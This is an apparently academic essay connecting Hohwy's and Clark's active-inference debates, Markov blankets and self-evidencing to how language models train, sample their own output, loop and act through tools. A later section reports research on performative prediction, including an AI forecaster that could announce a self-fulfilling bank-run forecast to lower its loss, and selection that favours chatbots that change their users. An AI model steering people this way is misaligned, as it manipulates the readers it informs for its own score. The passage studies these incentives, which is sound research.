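When the fielder is at the right spot, the ratio grows steadily. If its growth slows, the fielder should run forwards, and if it speeds up, back. The fielder doesn't need to know where the ball will land. Clark concludes that the senses work here as an open channel between the fielder and the world, instead of supplying material for an inner reconstruction of the scene.

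Hohwy replies that a brain can predict steady growth, treat any departure from it as an error and reduce the error by running. This model is better than a textbook calculation because it is simpler. He is right that all of this could happen inside the fielder's brain, so the example gives no reason to move the boundary.

He then says that the strategy works only because the brain already models countless other things, including the wind and the ball's spin. This is less convincing, because if a headwind slows the ball, the ratio also grows more slowly and the fielder runs forwards, whether or not their brain represents the wind. A thermostat likewise corrects for a draught without modelling it.

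In *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon*, Hohwy separates the question of whether inner models are rich from the question of whether cognition happens inside a Markov blanket. By his definition, Clark counts as an internalist, and the two disagree mainly about how detailed the models are and how much action contributes. This definition makes internalism easier to defend, but also much weaker than the claim that the mind is in the head, since a Markov blanket could enclose both a head and a notebook.

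### A statistical tool and a physical boundary

Both sides in this dispute appeal to Markov blankets. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) argues that the literature has confused two kinds of Markov blanket. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a tool for making inferences with a statistical model. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a physical boundary between an agent and its environment.

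The Pearl blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. A vet who wants to estimate a mouse's core temperature can use the blanket to decide what to measure. Once she knows the values of the variables in it, the other variables in her model add no information about the temperature. The blanket depends on which variables she put into the model.

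Such a blanket needn't look like a physical boundary, because it includes the other causes of a variable's effects. Suppose a person's brain sends a signal to raise an arm half of the time, and a friend independently lifts the arm half of the time. The arm goes up if either acts. If we know only that the arm went up, there is a 67% chance that the brain sent the signal. If we then learn that the friend lifted the arm, the chance falls to 50%, and if we learn that the friend didn't, it rises to 100%. Since knowing what the friend did changes the probability that the brain sent the signal, even when we already know the arm's position, the blanket around the brain has to include the friend's action.

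Nobody would conclude that the friend is part of the surface of this person's mind. We could avoid this result by using the signal that leaves the spinal cord instead of the arm's position. Knowing the friend's action would then add no information about the brain, provided the arm sends no signals back. This is close to where Hohwy puts the boundary, which is sensible. But we made the blanket fit inside the body by choosing a different variable because we already had an idea of where the person ended.

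So Hohwy's conclusion doesn't follow from the mathematics alone. Even if there is a blanket around the nervous system, that doesn't imply that the inside represents the outside, or that everything mental is on the inside. He needs further premises for both claims, such as his assumption that mental processes consist of minimizing prediction error.

Clark can't do so either. An animal has many blankets, some of which change, so we can describe many systems, but this doesn't show that any of the wider ones is a mind. Some blanket presumably surrounds Otto, his notebook and the museum together, and hardly anyone would call that system a mind. To include the notebook and leave out the museum, we need a reason that isn't statistical, for example that Otto always has the notebook with him and believes what he reads in it without checking. The enactive reading likewise needs an argument that a generative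 model belongs to whatever it describes.

### Causal embedding and epistemic solitude

In the first chapter of his 2026 book, Hohwy describes the agent's position as "inescapable causal embedding but with profound epistemic solitude". He intends this description to do justice to both the embodied and the detached sides of our experience, and says he is suspicious of philosophies that emphasize only one.

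The two halves are compatible because being affected by something is different from knowing about it. A submarine's crew are in constant causal contact with the sea, which holds up the vessel and resists its rudder, but they know about the rocks ahead only through their instruments. A mouse likewise depends on its nest and its blood supply, but it finds out about the nest through its senses. Enactivists are right about the dependence, and Hohwy can agree with them without giving up his own view.

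An agent secluded behind its boundary can still know something about the world outside. In *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon*, Hohwy argues that an agent which keeps succeeding in its actions synchronizes the outside causes with itself, much as Huygens's clocks synchronized with each other. Its predictions could not keep coming true unless it had got something right about how those causes relate to one another. An agent that only watched would have more room for error, because it would never have to make the world match its expectations.

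"Solitude" is ambiguous between two claims. The first is that an agent learns about its surroundings only through signals that cross its boundary. This is plausible, and it is true of any system that has a boundary. If Otto and his notebook form one agent, that agent also learns about the museum only through such signals. The second claim is that in humans the boundary is at the senses. Hohwy clearly holds this too, since he writes that the mind's activity happens only within the system, "blanketed behind our sensory organs".

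The book's method can support only the claim about signals, because an a priori argument that applies equally to a bacterium can't show that a human mind stops at the retina. Anatomy could help by showing where the nervous system compares predictions with incoming signals. If researchers found no such comparison in the spinal cord, Hohwy would have to move that part of the boundary. But anatomy can't settle whether a mind may include anything besides the tissue that makes the comparisons, which is what he and Clark disagree about in the case of Otto.

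## What training a sequence predictor does to its model evidence

A language model's observations are easier to identify than a mouse's, because they are the text in its training data. It is harder to say what gains evidence when the model predicts that text well.

A language model is a sequence predictor, a system that gives probabilities to the next item in a sequence. Its items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers start with a neural network whose weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, are random. Given the words "the cold mouse ran back to its", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the next word in the text is "nest" and the network gave it a probability of 5%. The loss on that token is its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, which is 3.00 nats. A separate program, the optimizer,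 then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. If this raises the probability of "nest" to 6%, the loss falls to 2.81 nats.

Training repeats this over an enormous amount of text, and developers track the average loss per token. A network that gives equal probabilities to 50,000 tokens has an average loss of 10.8 nats. If training lowers the average to 2 nats, the network is about as uncertain as if seven tokens were equally likely.

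The network outputs the probability of the next token directly, so the training program can calculate the surprisal exactly, without variational free energy.

### From single items to the whole sequence

The probability of a sequence is the probability of its first item, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so

−ln p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | m) = −ln p(x₁ | m) − ln p(x₂ | x₁, m) − … − ln p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, m)

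Here x₁ to xₙ are the items and m is the model. The left side is the surprisal of the whole sequence, which is the negative logarithm of the model evidence. A Bayesian predictor averages over everything it is uncertain about and updates its beliefs after each item, so its surprisals for successive items add up exactly to the surprisal of the sequence.

Suppose a coin lands heads, heads, tails. One model, the learner, starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss. The other model treats the coin as fair and gives heads a probability of 1/2 on every toss, whatever the earlier results.

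| Toss | Learner's probability | Learner's surprisal | Fair-coin probability | Fair-coin surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/2 | 0.693 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| Heads | 2/3 | 0.405 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| Tails | 1/4 | 1.386 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| Whole sequence | 1/12 | 2.485 | 1/8 | 2.079 |

The fair-coin model has 1.5 times as much evidence as the learner, because the learner spread its probability over many biases that don't fit the tosses well. With a longer sequence, the learner can have more evidence than the fair-coin model. If the coin lands heads 80 times in 100, the learner's total surprisal is 52.3 nats and the fair-coin model's is 69.3.

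More evidence doesn't guarantee better predictions. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a model's evidence, which is how probable the data were under the model before it learned from them, from how well the model predicts new data afterwards. Suppose the coin really lands heads 80% of the time. After the three tosses, the learner has less evidence than the fair-coin model but makes better predictions. It gives heads a probability of 60%, so its expected surprisal on the next toss is 0.592 nats, compared with 0.693 for the fair-coin model.

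### One setting of the weights at a time

A Bayesian neural network would average its predictions over every possible setting of its weights, but ordinary training uses one setting at a time. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (Lyle, Schut and colleagues, 2020) analyzes how using a single setting affects the sum of the losses.

A learner could instead predict each coin toss with a single bias, picked at random in proportion to its current beliefs. Its expected surprisals for heads, heads, tails are 1, 0.5 and 1.833 nats, for a total of 3.333, compared with 2.485 for the learner that averages over biases. On average, its total loss therefore overestimates the surprisal of the sequence and underestimates the model evidence. The gap of 0.848 nats is the sum of the divergences between its beliefs before and after each toss. Averaging several randomly chosen biases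 before each prediction narrows the gap.

In linear models and infinitely wide neural networks, gradient descent from random starting points can produce this kind of random pick, which let Lyle and colleagues prove that the training losses put a lower bound on the log evidence. They had no such proof for ordinary networks, so they tested the idea on small networks that classified pictures of clothing. Networks with a lower sum of training losses tended to do better on new pictures, which Lyle and colleagues describe as preliminary evidence.

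Lyle and colleagues interpret the sum as a measure of training speed, since a model that needs fewer examples to predict well accumulates less loss. Lotfi and colleagues reply that models which train faster don't always have more evidence, because a bad prediction at the start counts as much as a bad one later. The fair-coin model, for example, learns nothing but still has more evidence than the learner after three tosses. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) supports Lotfi and colleagues' point but treats the wider value of model evidence as debatable. Other theorems connect high evidence with good predictions on new data, provided the model also performs Bayesian inference correctly.

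### Going over the same data again

Developers sometimes train a network on the same data several times. If the coin learner treats the same three tosses as new, it gives them probabilities of 3/5, 4/6 and 2/7 on the second pass, and their total surprisal falls from 2.485 nats to 2.169. With more passes it approaches 1.910, the surprisal under a coin that lands heads two thirds of the time. The extra passes add no new tosses, so the learner is counting the same evidence repeatedly.

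A large network can even memorize its training data, which brings the loss close to zero. Lotfi and colleagues point out that we can always view the likelihood of one model as the evidence for another. We can therefore treat the memorizing weights as a model that assigned this exact dataset a high probability from the start. Its evidence is very high, but only because the optimizer used the dataset to choose it, and its predictions on new data may be poor.

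First-pass losses avoid this problem if the training program records each item's loss before the network trains on that item. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains how such losses can measure the number of bits needed to send the data. A sender and a receiver start with identical copies of a network. The sender encodes each token using a number of bits equal to its surprisal, and both then train their copies on it. At the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained weights, although the sender transmitted only the data. According to the paper, scoring items before training on them could matter when overfitting makes training and test losses diverge.

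The exact version of this method can require a lot of computation. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) explains that it would mean training a new network from scratch for every new item, so researchers add data in blocks instead.

Yang, Shi and colleagues used this kind of total to study trained weights in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (October 2026). From the total, they subtract the surprisal of the same data under the final network, and they call the difference the regret. For the coin learner, the final model gives the three tosses a surprisal of 1.938 nats, so the regret is 0.547 nats. For networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, they prove that the expected regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, given the kinds of weights this training tends to produce. On two standard sets of small images, networks with more regret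 also had a larger gap between training and test performance, with correlations above 0.9.

This result is more useful for real networks than the earlier proofs because it doesn't require gradient descent to behave like Bayesian inference. But the theorem may not apply to large language models, because they don't usually fit their training text almost perfectly. The experiments also used only images.

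### Whose evidence it is

The sender and receiver must agree beforehand on the network's architecture, starting weights and optimizer. These determine a probability for every possible dataset, whether or not the network does Bayesian averaging. This suggests three candidates for the "self" that training might gather evidence for: the weights, the architecture and the whole training process.

| Candidate | Its model evidence | Effect of training on that evidence |
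|---|---|---|
| Weights | The probability of the data under one setting | Rises as the optimizer replaces the setting |
| Architecture | The average over all settings, weighted by their starting probabilities | None |
| Training process | The product of the predictions made before each update | None for the whole dataset, though later items become less surprising |

During training, the optimizer replaces random weights with weights that give the data a much higher probability. The weights therefore seem the natural choice for the self-evidencing agent, but the random weights didn't gain this evidence themselves. If a model defines who an agent is, as Hohwy holds, each update produces a slightly different agent. A defender could answer that we still call a mouse the same mouse after learning changes its brain. This is fair, but the mouse's brain makes those changes itself, whereas a network's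 weights can't change without the optimizer.

After training, a predictor with fixed weights can still use the evidence in a single passage to compare hypotheses. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) analyses trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, as choosing between simpler and more complex patterns based on each pattern's model evidence from the prompt. Similarly, a predictor could start by assigning equal probability to the fair-coin model and the learner. After heads, heads, tails, it should assign 60% to the fair-coin model. This evidence supports a hypothesis about the text, so it doesn't make the weights any more likely to persist.

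The architecture has model evidence in the sense statisticians usually mean when they compare designs. Lyle and colleagues compared two infinitely wide designs on images of handwritten digits. As they added images, the log evidence fell less for the convolutional design, which looks for similar patterns in different parts of an image, than for a design without this structure. But training a network doesn't change the evidence for its architecture, just as the householder couldn't change the evidence for his model by thinking about the footprint. Any number of networks can also share an architecture, so it has no condition of its own to maintain.

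The training process is the best of the three candidates because it includes the optimizer, so the changes to the weights come from inside the system. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) likewise measures the information in a dataset relative to a learning algorithm. The process predicts each item, learns from it and usually has lower surprisal on later ones.

But a process that trains a network on a fixed collection of text can't influence what it observes. If the network expects "nest" and the text has "river", training continues from "river". Hohwy says that a system which only perceives and learns can revise its beliefs but can't change the sensory evidence for its model. The training process therefore meets only the first of the four criteria for self-evidencing, although its situation changes if the network's output returns as input.

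### Whether evolution is any different

Developers also decide which networks to keep. They may discard the one with the lowest loss because it costs too much to run, or stop training a network while its loss is still falling. But if being selected from outside disqualifies a system, it may disqualify mice too. Mice don't choose the expectations they are born with, and natural selection has removed many whose expectations were bad.

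Laboratory mice make the objection harder to dismiss, because a breeder decides which of them reproduce. Yet a laboratory mouse still shivers when cold and eats when hungry, and would die otherwise, so outside selection is compatible with self-evidencing. The important difference is that the mouse has to keep itself alive between selections, while a file of weights can sit on a disk for years without predicting anything.

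Like the heating controller, the file may last only as long as its owner values its predictions. That doesn't mean the file maintains itself, just as we wouldn't say a painting maintains itself because people like it enough to look after it.

### Two meanings of self-supervision

Machine-learning researchers call next-token training self-supervised because the correct answers come from the text itself. The training program hides part of the data and has the network predict it, so nobody needs to label examples by hand.

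Hohwy points out that this makes it a kind of supervised learning, with the data as the supervisor. He uses "self-supervision" for a system that relies only on itself and its own exploration to determine what counts as a mistake. Here, the loss function sets the standard of correctness, and the developers chose the loss function. If they reversed its sign, the optimizer would make the correct next token less probable. The network would predict steadily worse, and nothing inside it would register this as an error.

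If the "self" is the whole training process, the loss function is part of it, and the standard is in that sense internal. But the process still doesn't explore. Developers choose the text and its order, whereas a mouse that can't tell whether its nest is warm can go and find out. Hohwy similarly suggests that if a designer has fixed a machine's possible actions in advance, the designer may have done the active inference for it.

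Hohwy's contrast is less sharp for real animals. He acknowledges that organisms do a good deal of supervised learning, including what he calls "supervision by nature". A mouse that learns to avoid a food after it makes her ill gets a correction from the world, but she has to act to get it, by eating the food.

### Learning about the world without acting in it

*Generating meaning* (2024), by Giovanni Pezzulo, Thomas Parr, Paul Cisek, Andy Clark and Karl Friston, makes the strongest case against passive systems from within active inference. According to the summary in *Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* (2026), Pezzulo and his co-authors argue that living things learn what the world is like by predicting the consequences of their own actions, whereas generative AI systems learn statistical patterns passively and so may only mimic understanding. They suggest that future systems could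 do better by interacting with the world through a body.

Acting provides information that watching can't. Suppose a mouse notices that a nest is warm whenever its littermates are there. They might be warming the nest, or they might go there because it is already warm. Models of both explanations can give the same probability to everything the mouse has seen, so the mouse can't use model evidence to choose between them. But it can settle in a cold burrow and, if its littermates join it, find out whether the burrow warms up.

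A language model can't run this test, but its training text may include an account by someone who did. *Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* accepts that language models don't operate under the free energy principle but argues that they still acquire part of our model of the world. People build that model by acting, and language models learn from the text people write about the world, much as other people learn from them without checking for themselves. The paper cites a test in which language models predicted the outcomes of neuroscience studies with an average accuracy of 81.4%, compared with 63.4% for human experts.

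This is good evidence that passive training can produce useful knowledge. The paper also assumes that similar behaviour points to similar internal models. That assumption is less secure, because the two models of the nest fit the same observations but attribute them to different causes. Even if it holds, an accurate model of the world does not make a system self-evidencing, as weather-forecasting programs show.

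*The Missing Reward* (Wen, 2025) proposes using language models as the world models of active inference agents, which would act on their own preferences instead of external rewards. In one example, a laboratory assistant's sample unexpectedly turns acidic. If the assistant prefers not to spill corrosive chemicals, it will measure the acidity and then neutralize the sample carefully, without needing a separate penalty for each possible accident. Such an assistant could influence its observations and model the consequences of its actions. But someone would still have to give it the preference for avoiding spills, so the developers' choices would be built into the agent rather than removed.

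### Agents with something at stake

In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) ask how an artificial agent could be the source of its own values, needs and goals. Following the enactivists, they require the agent to be autonomous, meaning that it has a precarious network of processes that maintains itself. They also require it to be adaptive, meaning that it can regulate its interactions with the environment to avoid situations that would threaten this network. Events can then be good or bad by the agent's own standards, because some help it to continue and others don't.

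By this test, nothing is at stake for a language model in training. A bad prediction leads the optimizer to change the weights, but it doesn't damage any process that the network needs to maintain. Kiverstein and colleagues also deny that a statistical correlation between a system and its surroundings is enough to make the system's states meaningful to it. A low loss shows that the network has captured many correlations in text, so by their account a low loss wouldn't be enough to make the network's states meaningful to it.

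Kiverstein and colleagues leave open the possibility of artificial agents. Engineers have found it difficult to build machines that produce and maintain their own bodies, so another approach is to build robots with self-sustaining patterns of perception and movement. For example, a robot's habit of following walls might fade unless the robot kept finding walls to follow. The habit would then be precarious, and the robot could protect it by staying near walls. Kiverstein and colleagues suggest that adaptive active inference could describe such agents mathematically, but as far as they know, nobody has yet built the models this would require.

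Kiverstein and colleagues also discuss two objections. Aguilera and colleagues found that the mathematics applies to systems whose interactions with their surroundings are symmetrical, but an agent is supposed to have more control over the interaction than its surroundings do. Other critics say that a system that returns to a steady state forgets its history, whereas a habit depends on history. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that some systems keep moving between patterns without settling into any, and could retain the effects of what they have done.

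Even if the models worked, it would be unclear whether anything was at stake for the robot. If its habit of following walls faded, the robot would still exist, with its battery charged and its motors running. Kiverstein and colleagues would have to show that the agent consists of its habits, so that it would cease to exist if it lost enough of them.

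## Predictors that meet their own output

During training, a language model predicts text that people wrote. When someone uses the finished model, it samples a token from its predicted probabilities, adds that token to the text and predicts the next one from the result. After a few paragraphs, it may be predicting mostly from its own words. Its output can also change the events it predicts, become training data for its successors or run a computer command whose result the model then reads.

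A mouse gathers evidence by acting and then sensing the result. A predictor whose output reaches its input is in a similar loop, but whether this makes it self-evidencing depends on how the output gets there and what the predictor uses it as evidence for.

### Mistaking a sample for an observation

Suppose someone has one of two coins, and a model considers them equally likely. The first lands heads 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, so the model gives heads a probability of 50%. If the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first coin from 50% to 90%. The probability of heads on the next toss is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

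Now suppose that nobody tosses the coin. The model samples "heads" from its own prediction and adds the word to the text. If it treats the word as a report of a real toss, it again moves from 50% to 82%. If it had sampled "tails", it would have moved to 18%. In both cases the correct probability is still 50%, because the model has learned nothing about the coin.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. A real toss is evidence about the coin because the coin helped to cause the result. The sampled word came from the model's own random draw, so it is an action. Ortega and colleagues mark actions with the "do" operator from the mathematics of causation:

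P(first coin | heads) = 0.9

P(first coin | do(heads)) = 0.5

If the model keeps sampling and counting its samples as evidence, it soon becomes almost certain of one coin. The average surprisal of its samples falls from 0.693 nats towards 0.325, so it seems to be predicting better, but its predictions of real tosses get worse. After one sampled "heads", its expected surprisal on a real toss is 0.957 nats, compared with 0.693 if it had ignored the sample.

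Ortega and colleagues illustrate the problem with a five-armed gambling machine. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The model imitates an expert who knows which arm is best and chooses it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Seeing the expert choose an arm therefore multiplies the odds that it is the best, relative to any other arm, by six. If the model counts its own choice as the same evidence, it also multiplies the odds by six, while a loss on that arm only divides them by three. The model can thus try an arm, lose, and end up with twice the odds that the arm is the best.

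A model that reasoned like this settled on the wrong arm in two of three twenty-round runs. In another three runs, the model learned only from the payouts and was mostly choosing the best arm by the end. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the difference.

Brains may avoid the same mistake by tracking their own motor signals, which Ortega and colleagues mention as a possible reason people can't tickle themselves.

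The delusion does little harm if the model soon gets good observations. Suppose it wrongly counts one sampled "heads" as evidence, and three real tosses then land tails. It gives the first coin a probability of 1.2% instead of the correct 0.14%, which is still low enough to identify the coin.

A model is also sometimes right to treat its own words as settling a question. Ortega and colleagues point out that the correct inference depends on what causes what. If a model writing a detective story names the butler as the murderer, the butler is the murderer, and the rest of the story should fit. But telling a customer what is on a restaurant's menu doesn't change the menu.

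A model could learn to make this distinction if, after each of its choices, an expert revealed what they would have chosen. Training would then penalize the model for giving the expert's choice a low probability. Recordings of experts are generally not enough, because they don't show what the expert would have done after the model's choice.

### Repetition and earlier mistakes

Language models can also reinforce their own output by copying it. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave a model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and measured the probability it assigned to each word. After a single repetition, more than 90% of the words became more probable. The probabilities kept rising with more repetitions, then levelled off. People very rarely write the same sentence twice in a row, so the model wasn't just imitating its training text. Xu and colleagues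 suggest that it had learned a shortcut of finding an earlier passage that matches the current one and copying what came next. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that ten repetitions made a sentence significantly more probable in every language model tested.

Newer models that reason at length before answering can still get caught in loops. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, wrote 700 problems likely to cause loops, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes. A small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, looped on 62% of them. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two commercial models from 2025, looped on about 5% with reasoning turned on, and never on problems from a standard mathematics competition. In the open models that Duan and colleagues examined more closely, the reasoning circled around the same ideas before it repeated the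 same words. Once the words repeated, the model's uncertainty about the next token dropped almost to zero.

A model stuck in a loop has reached something like the dark room, where nothing surprising happens. It gets there because sampling picks one probable token at a time and copying makes the same tokens more probable, not because the procedure searches for low surprisal over the whole text. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that loops are especially common when the settings favour the most probable token. The loop also gives the model no information about the problem it was trying to solve.

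A model's mistakes can also lead it to make more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number attached to each. Each turn, they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. They then edited the record of earlier turns to vary the number of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. This makes sense for a system trained to continue text, because wrong answers in the record are evidence that the writer is bad at arithmetic.

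Models that reasoned before answering were not affected by the errors, and the best of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn. The difficulty of each step also matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models only had to add one to a written counter, and they kept count where models keeping a running total had failed.

Reasoning may not protect a model from misleading text within the reasoning itself. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted a model working out its next move on a grid and inserted a sentence saying that a different move was correct. The model always switched to the inserted move when it had been less than 70% likely to make its original one, and still switched 62.5% of the time when it had been at least 95% likely to. Neutral sentences of a similar form had much less effect. The model treated someone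 else's sentence as its own conclusion, which is the reverse of the mistake with the coin.

A frozen model that meets its own words therefore does influence its input, but this influence often makes its inferences worse.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A prediction can also affect its own accuracy by changing what people do. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction*. In their example, a bank that expects a customer to default on a loan charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Other performative predictions defeat themselves, as when drivers avoid a road because of a forecast of heavy traffic.

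Suppose 70% of a group of customers would default if the bank forecast 50%, and each ten-point increase in the forecast raises the default rate by two points. If the bank forecasts 70%, 74% of the customers default. It retrains its model on the new data and forecasts 74%, and then 74.8% default. With further retraining, the forecasts converge on 75%, where the forecast and the outcome agree. Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged.

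Such a forecast often exists. According to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), the economists Grunberg and Modigliani showed in 1954 that one must exist if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. The proof for a single probability uses a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. A continuous response is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where the forecast and the outcome are equal.

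But a stable forecast need not have the smallest error. In the loan example, the bank's expected squared error is 0.188 at the stable forecast of 75%. If it forecasts 83% instead, the actual risk rises to 77% and the squared error falls to 0.183. This forecast is too high, but it makes the customers' outcomes easier to predict. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that stable points can be arbitrarily worse than the best available prediction.

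A stable forecast fits data that the bank helped to produce. The bank resembles the agent that wore a path through a grid without planning to. When the bank retrains its model, it treats each new set of defaults as a fact about its customers and ignores how the forecast contributed. An active inference agent would choose its forecast partly for the effect on what it later observes.

### Whether training rewards making predictions come true

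Forecasters are often scored on the probability they gave to what happened. A scoring rule is "proper" if reporting one's real beliefs gives the highest expected score. The logarithmic rule is proper, and its score is the negative of the loss used to train language models. However, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecast can't affect the event.

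Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop this assumption. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability *p* that a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be correct. We can use the formula to compare them with two forecasts that would be slightly wrong:

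| Forecast | Actual probability of a run | Expected surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 8.6% | 0.301 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.252 |

An AI that chose its forecast to minimize expected surprisal would announce a 97% chance of a run and very probably cause one. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the best score almost never exactly matches the probabilities that result from announcing it. Changing the scoring rule can make the gap as small as we like when there are only two outcomes, but not when there are more, as when a language model chooses among thousands of tokens.

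The result is different if training treats the outcome as given and only moves the forecast towards it, as in the loan example. An AI that starts below 60% ends up at 10%, and one that starts above it ends up at 90%. Both forecasts are honest, and training doesn't select the one with the lower surprisal. Oesterheld and colleagues think such an AI could be safer for this reason. The same loss function can therefore produce an AI that steers its readers or one that doesn't, depending on whether training accounts for the forecast's influence.

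Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in practice in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They had a program predict two random numbers at every step. Both numbers averaged zero, so zero was the best prediction for each. But if the program predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number would not vary in the next step. The program could therefore make the next step easier to predict by making a worse prediction now.

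Ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this opportunity, because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the error just made, without accounting for later errors. Krueger and colleagues then trained many copies of the program in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often learned to predict more than 0.5. Copies that happened to do so made their later task easier, so they tended to survive. Krueger and colleagues say that selection revealed an incentive that was already present but hidden from gradient descent.

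In a simulated news service, selection also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. One remedy was to rotate the programs through different copies of the environment, so that one program's effort benefited another. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

A company adds a similar kind of selection when it releases several versions of a chatbot and keeps whichever does best with its users. Even if each version learned by gradient descent alone, the company could end up with one that changes its users.

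### Output that returns as training data

Some of what a language model writes ends up in the training data of later models. In 2023 this was the main way a model's actions could affect what its successors observed. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue that language models fit the theory of active inference except that they lack a tight loop between action and perception. The models already act, because people publish their text, carry out their plans and pick up their ideas, and other programs use their output. But at the time, developers trained a new generation only about once a year and mostly didn't feed the effects of the old one back into it.

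Kulveit and colleagues therefore consider the passivity of language models a matter of degree. They foresee three ways developers might feed a model's output back into training, each a tighter loop than the last. A new model could learn from published text that an older one wrote, developers could fine-tune a model on its conversations with users, or a model could keep learning while people use it.

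Suppose human writers write "heads" 50% of the time in some context, and a badly trained model produces it 82% of the time. If its successor is trained on equal parts human text and the old model's text, it will produce "heads" 66% of the time, and the next model, trained the same way on its predecessor's text, 58%. The error shrinks because the human text keeps correcting it. If all the training text came from the old model, the figure would stay at 82%. Ortega and colleagues have this extreme case in mind when they warn that retraining a model on its own text would only confirm its biases.

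A model's output can also change the data if the model always picks its most probable word. Suppose human writers use some word 60% of the time and the model always uses it. An equal mix of human and model text contains the word 80% of the time, and the average surprisal falls from 0.673 nats to 0.500. The model has made its successor's data more predictable, though its words weren't chosen for that purpose.

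Kulveit and colleagues predict that as the loop closes, models will learn from prediction error alone to change the world to match their predictions. Experiments by Krueger and colleagues suggest that, besides a closed loop, this requires a training method that favours outputs that lower later loss. Gradient descent on a collection of text doesn't favour such outputs by itself, but selection among successive models might, if developers kept the models whose influence on the web had made the next round of training easier.

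Even then, a line of models, rather than any single model, would gather the evidence. Kulveit and colleagues say that the models must be similar enough to "self-identify" with their successors. This condition is hard to meet because developers often change a model's architecture, data and purpose between generations.

### Agents that use tools

A coding agent is a language model that can run commands on a computer. It writes a program, runs it and reads the error message a few seconds later. The message depends both on what the agent did and on facts it didn't control, such as how the computer is set up, so it gives the agent the kind of observation that was missing when the model sampled its own coin toss. If the agent writes that its program works and the test fails, it has a reason to revise that claim.

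Within a single task, tool-using agents of 2025 and 2026 have closed the feedback loop that Kulveit and colleagues found open. They had already counted web search and reinforcement learning from human feedback as minimal versions of this loop, but found no link from a model's actions after release to its later training. An agent with fixed weights can use the error message for the rest of the task, but its weights stay the same unless the developers train it on the record of that task.

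Reinforcement learning with tools does let the consequences of an agent's actions change its weights. The agent attempts a task many times, and the training program makes the actions in successful attempts more probable. But this rewards success rather than accurate prediction. An agent that ran the same harmless command repeatedly could keep its surprisal low, but it would receive no reward. Wen objects that even agents that learn from their own experience depend on rewards that people designed.

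Researchers can also train a language model to predict the consequences of actions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts what a computer environment would return after an agent's action. The researchers used these predictions to train agents. When the simulated environment is a search engine, the model has the answer the agent is looking for and must keep it out of unrelated search results. This shows that language models can learn a good deal about the consequences of actions. But an agent trained this way learns from another model's predictions, and if those are wrong, the agent may learn actions that work only in the simulation.

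The usual measurements of agents don't show how much they gain from the loop. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take people. But an agent might complete a long task because it learns from each result or because it knew what to do from the start. To separate the two, researchers could record the probability an agent gives to each result before seeing it. They could then compare an agent that chose its own commands with a copy that only read the same number of results from commands someone else chose. If the first agent were quicker to learn to predict the computer's responses, it would be gaining evidence by acting.

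### The four criteria applied

Unlike a model training on fixed text, a chat model with frozen weights can influence its input, which includes its own words and the user's replies to them. But some of what it uses as evidence may be its own output.

The tool-using agent comes closest to modelling the consequences of its actions. It can predict what several commands would do and choose among them, which a bacterium probably can't do. The experiment with inserted sentences suggests that what the agent writes in its reasoning affects its choice.

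A bacterium's survival depends on how well its responses fit its surroundings. If it keeps swimming away from food, it starves. An AI agent that predicts badly may fail its task or delete its own files, but its developers can start another copy from the same weights.

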